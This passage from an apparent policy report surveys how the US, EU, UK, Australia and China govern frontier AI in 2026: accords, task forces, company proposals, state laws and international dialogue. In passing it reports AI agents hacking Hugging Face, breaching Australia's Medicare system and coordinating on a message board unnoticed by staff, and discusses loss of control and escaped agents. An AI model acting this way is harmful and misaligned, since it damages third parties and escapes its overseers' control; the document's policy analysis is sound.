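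Low-regret measures may also be too weak if the fears prove right. A duty to report incidents does not stop a company from training a model it cannot control. Fist and colleagues would therefore define in advance when automated research becomes too risky. If a company reached that point, the government would give it incentives to move resources into safety work or wider use of existing AI. They are not certain that such pacing would do more good than harm, but they say it will be impossible without preparation. RAND gives similar advice. According to Clark, its "Freedom of Action" strategy would have the government spend money now to keep its options open and plan for emergencies.

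Townhall proposes a simpler rule requiring each frontier developer to use at least 75% of its computing power to serve customers and researchers. An inspector could check that fairly easily, but the rule would limit a company's research whether or not it was dangerous, and could restrict safety research too. A threshold based on risk is harder to write, and the government would need its own experts to tell when a company had crossed it.

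## How has the United States government responded?

The federal government has so far regulated AI lightly. In early December 2026, no federal AI law required a company to have a frontier model audited, to report that its agents had broken into someone else's system, or to stop a dangerous training run. Federal policy consisted of presidential orders, promises by the companies, and a task force due to report in February 2027. Several states have passed binding laws.

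### Promises, orders and reversals

The federal government began with voluntary commitments, which the Biden White House obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023 and from more companies in September. On 30 October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, along with the results of their safety tests. In a national security memorandum in October 2024, he told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, ruled out some uses, and made tracking foreign spying on American AI companies a priority for intelligence agencies.

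President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later, he ordered his advisers to write an action plan within 180 days (order reproduced by CustomsMobile). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls Biden's policies "overreaching and harmful". It lists the measures that replaced them, including the July 2025 plan to remove burdensome regulations and a December 2025 order directed at state AI laws.

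In June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Trump moved partway back towards oversight. In an order on frontier AI and cybersecurity, he asked for 30 days of voluntary access to models before their release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The same week, he signed a directive on AI for the military and intelligence agencies that rescinded Biden's policy and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its rules on autonomous weapons, according to New Kerala's *Trump Signs Major AI Directive for US Military, Intelligence Security Framework* (2026). In May, the Pentagon had agreed with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

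The June review process confused the companies it was meant for. In early August, officials and the leading developers met at the White House and tried to clear up the confusion (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The administration kept the resulting framework private, and in September a coalition of groups asked it to publish the framework (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). They argued that legislators need to read it before they write safeguards into law, and that the public must be able to oversee the government as well as the companies. The administration could meet most of this request by publishing the procedure and keeping the technical thresholds secret.

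### What six companies promised in September

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" broadly, so the accord covers today's frontier models. The accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, and it fits on one page.

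The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's main clauses, in which each company promises four layers of control.

| Layer | What the company promises | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | How effective the controls must be |
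| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Whether the team can halt a model |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent body assess whether the controls work | Who qualifies, and who sees the findings |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive the reports | What happens if they do nothing |

The signatories also promise to meet regularly to set standards and accept that it may eventually make sense to write these steps into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

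The clause on hacking is the most specific, and OpenAI's agents would clearly have breached it when they attacked Hugging Face in July. But none of the four layers requires a company to tell the government or a victim about such an incident, and none mentions protecting model weights from theft. The accord therefore deals mainly with misuse and loss of control.

No court or agency can enforce the accord directly. Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose and pay its own auditor. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors follow common standards and a regulator inspects their work. The board committees also vary in strength. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder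 votes at Meta, so he could replace directors who displeased him.

On 3 December, officials met the signatories and announced some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies will form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for those controls. They "will aim to" have their independent board committees meet by then to review compliance.

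The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards are ready. Even so, the dates give legislators and journalists something definite to check, which the original page did not.

The meeting also addressed a more immediate worry, speculation that new models had made mathematical breakthroughs that could undermine some encryption, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Officials and the companies repeated the government's assessment that the companies' recent discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", but outsiders cannot test that assessment without seeing the discoveries.

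### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it. The vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

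Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice will take part from outside government. Hegseth and Michael have both opposed Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, so the company may doubt that it will get a neutral hearing.

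The White House's AI task force adopted a charter at its first meeting, on 15 October. This started a 120-day deadline for its report, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), so the report is due around 12 February 2027. The report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

The members also agreed on three pieces of work:

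- The President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology will assess risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models.
- The force will develop ways for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks", which are methods of getting round a model's safeguards.
- A new committee will coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, with members from the Justice Department and the FTC.

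The warning system could help most in the short term. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after its security team recorded it, and an agreed procedure might have cut that to a day or two. A voluntary procedure would not bind a developer that refused to join, and the charter reportedly includes the question of whether such warnings should be a legal duty. But the members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

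The force has little authority of its own. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that nothing the administration had released by early October gave the force a role in enforcing the accord. But its members can use their own agencies' powers, and Clayton has said they will examine existing law and consider what Congress could do. He points to finance, where the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked out risk models with the industry. Banks had a strong reason to cooperate because those regulators could punish them, a power Clayton does not have over AI developers.

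### Prosecutors and consumer protection

On 5 November, the Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which will work with Clayton's group. It targets foreign states and the groups they sponsor, international criminal organisations, and people or companies that commit fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche said the task force would stop "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology.

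The task force addresses theft, which the accord leaves out. However, prosecutors usually act after a secret has been stolen, and they can struggle to prove that a foreign government was involved. In the Linwei Ding case, a judge threw out the espionage convictions for that reason. The task force will probably do more good if it persuades companies to report suspicious employees early. Its announced purpose is mainly to protect American AI from outsiders, so it would not obviously help a hospital whose network an American company's AI agent had entered by accident.

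An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the accord did not prompt it.

The FTC could also help enforce the accord indirectly. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that advertised independent audits without carrying them out. Investors could make a similar complaint about a listed company. Such cases could penalize a company for false claims about safety, but not for honestly admitting that it had dropped its promises.

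### The case for light rules

The administration regards America's lead over China as a form of security and believes regulation would put that lead at risk. "The risk of not being first is high", Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Vance has also said he prefers working with the companies to regulating them, Robles reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

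MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* summarises a television interview in which Kupor gave the fullest defence of this policy. He said there was "no magical kill switch" that would stop other countries from advancing if the United States slowed down. He also argued that product liability law already makes developers responsible for harm, and that developers who believe they are releasing something they cannot control should take that responsibility seriously.

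Kupor's argument about China is a strong objection to a halt by the United States alone, but a much weaker one to audits and incident reports, which need not delay training. A $50 million audit would add only 0.1% to the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Several of the 2026 incidents led to weeks-long pauses, so a company might also progress faster if an auditor found a fault before it became a crisis.

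Liability law is useful but comes too late for the worst cases. A victim has to know whose system caused the harm and then prove it, and Hugging Face at first did not know which company's model had attacked it. No developer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Kupor seems to accept that liability is not enough, because he said "We're not just going to sit around and wait" and also wants the government to be able to verify what companies and their auditors report.

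Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). His task force has now commissioned a study of several of the same dangers.

House Democrats criticised the task force as a poor substitute for law. Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or only publicity, and Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authority. Trahan's point is stronger for now, because nobody can fairly judge the results before the report appears. A president can end a task force or abandon an accord at any time, and Biden's order lasted less than 15 months.

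### What people in the companies have asked for

Some of the pressure for binding rules comes from the industry. In the summer of 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking governments to "pace" frontier development. Fist and colleagues found empirical support for the employees' view that AI is progressing quickly towards automating AI research. They were less sure how much this would speed up AI in general or how severe the risks would be. They also feared that if governments did not prepare, a public backlash could lead to badly designed rules, such as broad bans on new data centres.

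Dario Amodei of Anthropic had already changed his position in June. Until then, his company had mostly asked for transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that political institutions move far too slowly for the technology. He wanted Trump's new order to go further and require testing for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

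The detailed proposal Anthropic published with the essay would cover a developer only if it trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. Covered developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that Anthropic wanted officials to review the thresholds every year and eventually base them on what models can do.

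In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 30 November, Amodei followed this with five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and they publicly report serious incidents.
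2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and a regulator can block a dangerous one.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The government can stop a company from training or using a model if its capabilities pass certain limits and the safeguards have not kept up.

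The principles go well beyond the accord. Under the accord, an auditor who finds a fault tells the company's board, whereas a regulator under Amodei's law could stop the work. The evaluators would also see more than an auditor who visits occasionally. Some OpenAI employees knew about the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and an evaluator with similar access might have heard about it and asked questions.

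The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. It is longer than the roughly eight weeks that OpenAI took to recognise what its agents were doing. It would also reduce the United States' lead over China, which Amodei estimates at six to twelve months. If all progress stopped during a single wait, that lead would shrink by between a sixth and a half. The actual loss would be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models, but the delay would recur with every major model.

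Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. They called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" and warned that humans might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding, even if its goals were good. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes the proposed limits as flexible.

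A limit of this kind would require a scale for comparing AI with people. Models already do better than most people at some tasks and worse at others, so an average score could hide a dangerous ability. Amodei's principles also need thresholds, but a regulator could do more under them before anyone agrees on where superintelligence begins.

Some critics think both essays ask for too little. Amodei opposes a complete pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because he expects great benefits from AI and does not want authoritarian states to build powerful systems first. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

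### Do the companies mean it?

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a company shapes regulation to its own advantage. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought Clark and Amodei sincerely believed what they said. He also quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were genuinely worried but called its mission hypocritical because the company was building the technology it warned about.

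Several of Amodei's terms would be strange choices for someone who only wanted to keep competitors out. The thresholds in the June proposal would exempt small companies. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), his November proposals would let states pass stricter laws and would leave companies liable for harm even if they had followed every rule. A company that wanted regulation to protect itself would normally ask for protection from lawsuits and state legislatures.

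Other parts of the programme would help Anthropic commercially. Tighter export controls and the measures Amodei wants against distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors. Mandatory evaluators would cost Anthropic little extra because it has already accepted them. A reputation for caution may also attract customers and investors, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November.

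Anthropic's conduct has also been mixed. It announced a training delay on 30 November, but smaller research projects are continuing. Earlier that month, it had released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Its own waiting period is 14 days, far short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei would require by law. He can argue that a company that waited three months alone would fall behind less careful ones, which is also his argument for a law.

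Amodei is therefore probably sincere, and his proposals would probably also benefit his company. Legislators can judge the proposals without settling the question of his motives. They can keep the parts that any careful regulator would want, such as incident reports and independent tests, and look harder at those that mainly burden competitors. The companies would help write the technical standards under almost any of these plans, because they employ most of the people who understand the models, and a regulator would be harder to mislead if it had its own experts.

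### Congress after the midterm elections

The Democrats won majorities in Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The Business Times reports that their victories, together with public concern about AI, have made safety legislation more likely. Congressional committees can summon executives and demand documents without the president's consent. But Trump can veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him.

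The existing Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act in October. Crowell & Moring say it contains many of the accord's principles, including internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation. If the act became law, these principles would bind companies that had not signed the accord, and would still bind signatories that changed their minds. Any bill, including the Sanders–Casar ban, lapses if it has not passed when the new Congress meets, and would have to be reintroduced.

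Administration officials will find it hard to call the FRONTIER Act's main ideas unreasonable, since the president has just signed a document that contains many of them. They can still object to penalties and new agencies. The White House's plan for AI legislation, released in March 2026, would create no new regulator and override state AI laws, according to a summary of AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

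Export controls have a better chance of passing soon. At the beginning of December, legislators were negotiating over whether to add three measures to the annual defence bill, which must pass before the end of 2026:

- The first would require closer tracking of Nvidia AI chips sold abroad.
- The second would further restrict the chip-making equipment that China can buy.
- The third would ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

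Anthropic and OpenAI both support the measures. Trump would find it harder to veto them as part of a defence bill than as separate bills. Legislators have also become more worried about gaps in export controls and arranged for Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to brief three House committees in private on his company's efforts to follow the rules.

The bills fit the administration's view that a lead over China makes the country safer. Amodei also argues for them on the grounds that a longer lead would let American companies develop their models more carefully. That could work, but the bills would not require any company to use the extra time for safety, and a company under pressure from American competitors might use it to build a bigger model. Export controls would therefore do more for safety if Congress combined them with rules for American developers.

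### The states

Congress has not passed binding rules for developers of advanced AI, but California, New York and Illinois have. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report the most serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, and developers had to begin registering in November, WXXI News reports. Illinois also requires safety audits. Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315.

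California has since created a process for validating AI auditors. This may also help the accord, because a company could answer some doubts about who checked its work by hiring a validated auditor. A federal task force with no power over the companies may in practice rely on a standard that a state wrote.

State laws have limits that matter for national security. California's reporting requirement mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, so a breach like the one in Australia might not count. State officials usually cannot see the classified information needed to judge a model's military uses, and they cannot control exports. Three states may also require much the same information in different forms, a burden the administration says it wants to remove.

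Trump's December 2025 order could not repeal these laws, because a president needs Congress or the courts to do that. Amodei instead wants Congress to set minimum national standards and let states add stricter ones. The Democrats' victories make Congress less likely to override the state laws without putting real duties in their place. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, about six weeks before Clayton's report is due.

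## How have other governments responded?

The US federal and state governments can pass laws for companies based in their own territory. Most other governments have no frontier developer at home, but they can set conditions for selling in their markets, test models, pay for computers and models of their own, or negotiate with the countries that host the leading companies. China is an exception because it has several strong developers and controls them much more closely than the United States controls its own.

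### Europe sets conditions for selling

The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in Europe, wherever the company has its headquarters. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now:

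- demand documents and information from a developer;
- examine a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary;
- require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In August the Commission asked developers for information about their security practices. It can fine a company that gives false answers to a formal request. Before fining any company, it must send its preliminary findings and hear the reply, so the August request is unlikely to lead to a fine by December.

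A company with a turnover of $40 billion would risk a fine of up to $1.2 billion, which is 2.4% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. A developer that expected to win a race for superintelligence might pay the fine and carry on. Withdrawal from the European market is a bigger threat, but it would also hurt European customers, who would lose the model as suddenly as they lost Claude Fable 5 in June, this time on the Commission's orders. The Commission can therefore threaten withdrawal convincingly only if the model is very dangerous or customers have a good substitute.

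The EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it leaves national security to the member states. The European Commission therefore cannot decide which model the French army buys, but it does have authority over many of the dangers that worry security officials. The code of practice that accompanies the Act calls on developers to assess whether a model could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people on a large scale or escape human control. To prevent theft, the code calls for protection against insiders and non-state attackers from outside, which is closer to RAND's third security level than to its fifth.

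The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still comply with the EU AI Act, though Meta has to show its compliance in some other way.

The Act has a larger gap for models that a company keeps to itself. It mostly covers models that developers put on the European market, so one that is never sold there may escape it. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July was unreleased. Woodward and Rogoyski complain that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models and too little to how they deploy them, where OpenAI's failure occurred. They add that any organisation can practise containment on its own computers without owning a frontier model.

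### European computers and European models

In April 2025 the European Commission set out plans for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. If each chip did the work of three H100s, five such centres would provide 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Google DeepMind alone had at the end of 2025. The American developers will have far more by the time the centres open, and European start-ups, universities and companies would have to share the centres' capacity. The centres would make Europe less dependent on foreign data centres, but it would still depend on foreign suppliers for the chips, which mostly come from American designers.

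Europe's public effort on models is much smaller. OpenEuroLLM, which is developing open models for European languages, has a budget of €37.4 million, roughly a twenty-fifth of what a single frontier training run may cost by 2027. France's Mistral is the region's best-known private developer. In 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder, which gives it a rich backer but does not close the gap in computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that smaller countries pool their capability regionally, which makes sense given that China and the United States control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI.

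### Britain can test what it is given

Britain's AI Security Institute probably understands frontier models better than any other public body outside the United States. It tests whether these models can attack networks, help with biological or chemical weapons, get around their own safeguards or act without permission. But it is part of a government department and has no statutory powers, so it cannot order a company to hand over a model. It did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before launch, and the White House then asked companies to hold back newer models. The institute therefore needs the companies' consent and, in practice, the US government's.

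Any government can test models that are already on sale, but one that tests only those can be months behind the companies' own staff. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on how well public models could carry out a simulated attack on a company. Over 18 months, the best of them had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and a full attempt cost about £65. None finished it, and the attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect. Within weeks, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that was not on sale and had completed a 32-step simulated attack.

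Chinese models are sometimes easier to examine than American ones. The institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched it. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two governments could warn their hospitals and banks about the model but had no power to delay the release of the weights.

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The government's AI update of September 2026 listed no such bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. The committee does not speak for the government or for Parliament as a whole, and ministers do not have to adopt its recommendations.

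A law could make testing by the institute a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Washington could still ask an American company to keep a model from British testers. The company would probably obey Washington and launch later in Britain, which is a much smaller market than the EU. Britain's own computers offer little bargaining power either. Isambard-AI, its best-known public AI supercomputer, has 5,448 chips, about 0.3% of OpenAI's estimated total at the end of 2025.

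### Australia moves from guidance to penalties

In December 2025 the Australian government published a national AI plan that relied mainly on existing laws. The Medicare breach led it to change its approach. By the autumn of 2026 it was planning mandatory safety standards with criminal penalties, according to HeadTopics.

An Australian parliamentary inquiry meanwhile questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI accepts that it should have warned Australia sooner. Both companies had to explain on the record how they look for such breaches, which Australians might not otherwise have learned. But an Australian committee cannot easily compel a witness in San Francisco to testify or inspect the companies' servers.

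Criminal penalties would give Australia more leverage, at least over companies with staff or assets in the country, but they could also discourage prompt reporting. An engineer who expects to be prosecuted for admitting a breach may call a lawyer before telling the victim, which would lengthen the kind of delay that embarrassed OpenAI. It would be safer to punish concealment severely and treat prompt reports leniently. Aviation regulators have long used a similar approach to get pilots to report mistakes.

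### China directs its own developers

The Chinese government has far more power over its AI developers than any Western government has over theirs. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before it was due. It would have been the world's largest share sale. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised the regulators, and most Chinese executives probably took the halt as a warning.

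China's main rules for chatbots and similar products are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion, it must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. A technical standard for testing the model requires the company to prepare at least 2,000 questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse. Many of the forbidden subjects are political, such as inciting people to overthrow the state. A model could pass this test and still be very capable of carrying out cyberattacks, for example on hospitals.

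The measures also exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. The Chinese government has published broader, non-binding guidance that covers loss of control and weapons. Chinese law therefore has much the same gap on internal models as European law, although Chinese officials have other ways to find out what a company is doing and to make it stop.

The Chinese state also steers what developers build and which hardware they use. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan, which is mostly about spreading AI through the economy and aims to have new AI devices and agents in use across more than 70% of the relevant market by 2027. On hardware, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips that Washington would license because they are trying to build their own chip industry (The Straits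 Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thinks they are probably many years behind. Bessent has an interest in presenting American controls as effective, though a shortage of orders would also fit a Chinese policy of self-reliance.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore, complied with Chinese law on exports and investment. Such measures make it harder for talent and technology to leave China. They could also hinder scientific cooperation on safety, since researchers who cannot travel would find it hard to work on the kind of joint team Susan Rice imagines.

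China also offers AI to other countries. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. A government worried about an American export order may find these partnerships attractive, though it would then depend on China for some of what it used to get from the United States.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

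The American and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in May 2024, then held none for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls the gap remarkable, given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents had occurred. The 2024 talks led to a modest agreement later that year between President Biden and President Xi Jinping that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

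Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said the two countries needed to work together to develop AI and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When the presidents next met, in Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and promised a separate channel for warning each other about incidents.

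The U.S. and Chinese governments published almost the same text but used different names for their dialogue. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, which he prefers because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The difference matters because an official could think that a channel for "SI incidents" was only for machines far beyond human ability.

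The leaders also described the dialogue's purpose differently. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. In China's account of their talks, he also proposed that they jointly prevent its misuse and abuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Beijing later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

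In November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough and the White House did not immediately publish its own account. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China's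 Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

The most concrete result was Bessent's statement to CNBC the next day that both presidents wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks included this.

Without a text, it is hard to know what they agreed. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, but in the same interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, that would meet the second standard but not the first. Under either standard, an officer who approved every recommendation within two seconds would still count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told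 VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone had clearly defined which decisions humans must make. Neither government could easily verify that the other was meeting either standard, since an outside observer cannot see whether a person or a program approved a strike.

The warning channel has similar problems. According to InfoCom, it had no starting date when the leaders announced it in September, and they had not said which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that officials had still not settled the details two months later.

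A channel between Washington and Beijing could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry, a call from Washington might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. But officials can pass on only what they know, and OpenAI took several days to recognise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. No federal law requires an American developer to report such an accident, so the White House might learn of it from the Chinese. Beijing may hear from its companies sooner, because Chinese rules give operators of critical infrastructure as little as an hour to report a serious cyber incident. However, an escaped agent's attack on a foreign network might not count as one.

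A crisis channel also works only if officials answer it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Technical staff who know each other and routinely exchange small warnings would be more likely to use the channel in a crisis than ministers who had kept it for emergencies.

The dialogue is far from the mutual freeze that Rice proposes. Neither government has offered to stop training AI models, and Trump and Xi do not seem to have discussed inspections. They were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Realistic results would be a starting date for the channel and a written list of incidents.

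### The United Nations and "globalist regulation"

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, two executives whose companies were developing advanced AI, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the technology could be a risk to everyone, the Associated Press reported. The briefing let governments without frontier developers hear from both men directly, but it gave them no way to check what they heard.

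The UN Security Council has the strongest formal powers of any international body available, since it can impose binding sanctions. But the United States and China are permanent members and either can veto a resolution, so the Council cannot restrain AI developers in either country unless that country's government agrees.

Trump has ruled out international regulation of AI for now. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not permit it. In the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and people had to be careful with it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his position with Xi's call for human control. The contrast is real but somewhat flattering to Beijing, because Xi can speak warmly of international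 cooperation while Washington blocks any agreement that might require him to open Chinese laboratories to inspectors.

Trump objects specifically to global rules, so deals between two governments remain possible. The EU can also still enforce its own law, though American officials could retaliate with tariffs or limits on access to models.

### Which tools work without the companies' consent?

| Tool | Knowledge | Leverage | Consent needed |
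|---|---|---|---|
| Market rules (EU) | documents, incident reports, access for testing | fines, withdrawal from the market | none, if the company wants to sell there |
| Tests before release (UK) | abilities of unreleased models | very little | the company's, and in practice Washington's |
| Tests of public models | abilities of models already on sale | very little | none |
| Parliamentary inquiry (Australia) | testimony that is hard to check | bad publicity | usually, for witnesses abroad |
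| Public computing and models | experienced staff | a fallback if a supplier withdraws | none from developers, but chips from foreign suppliers |
| Direct control (China) | whatever officials can extract | very strong | none |
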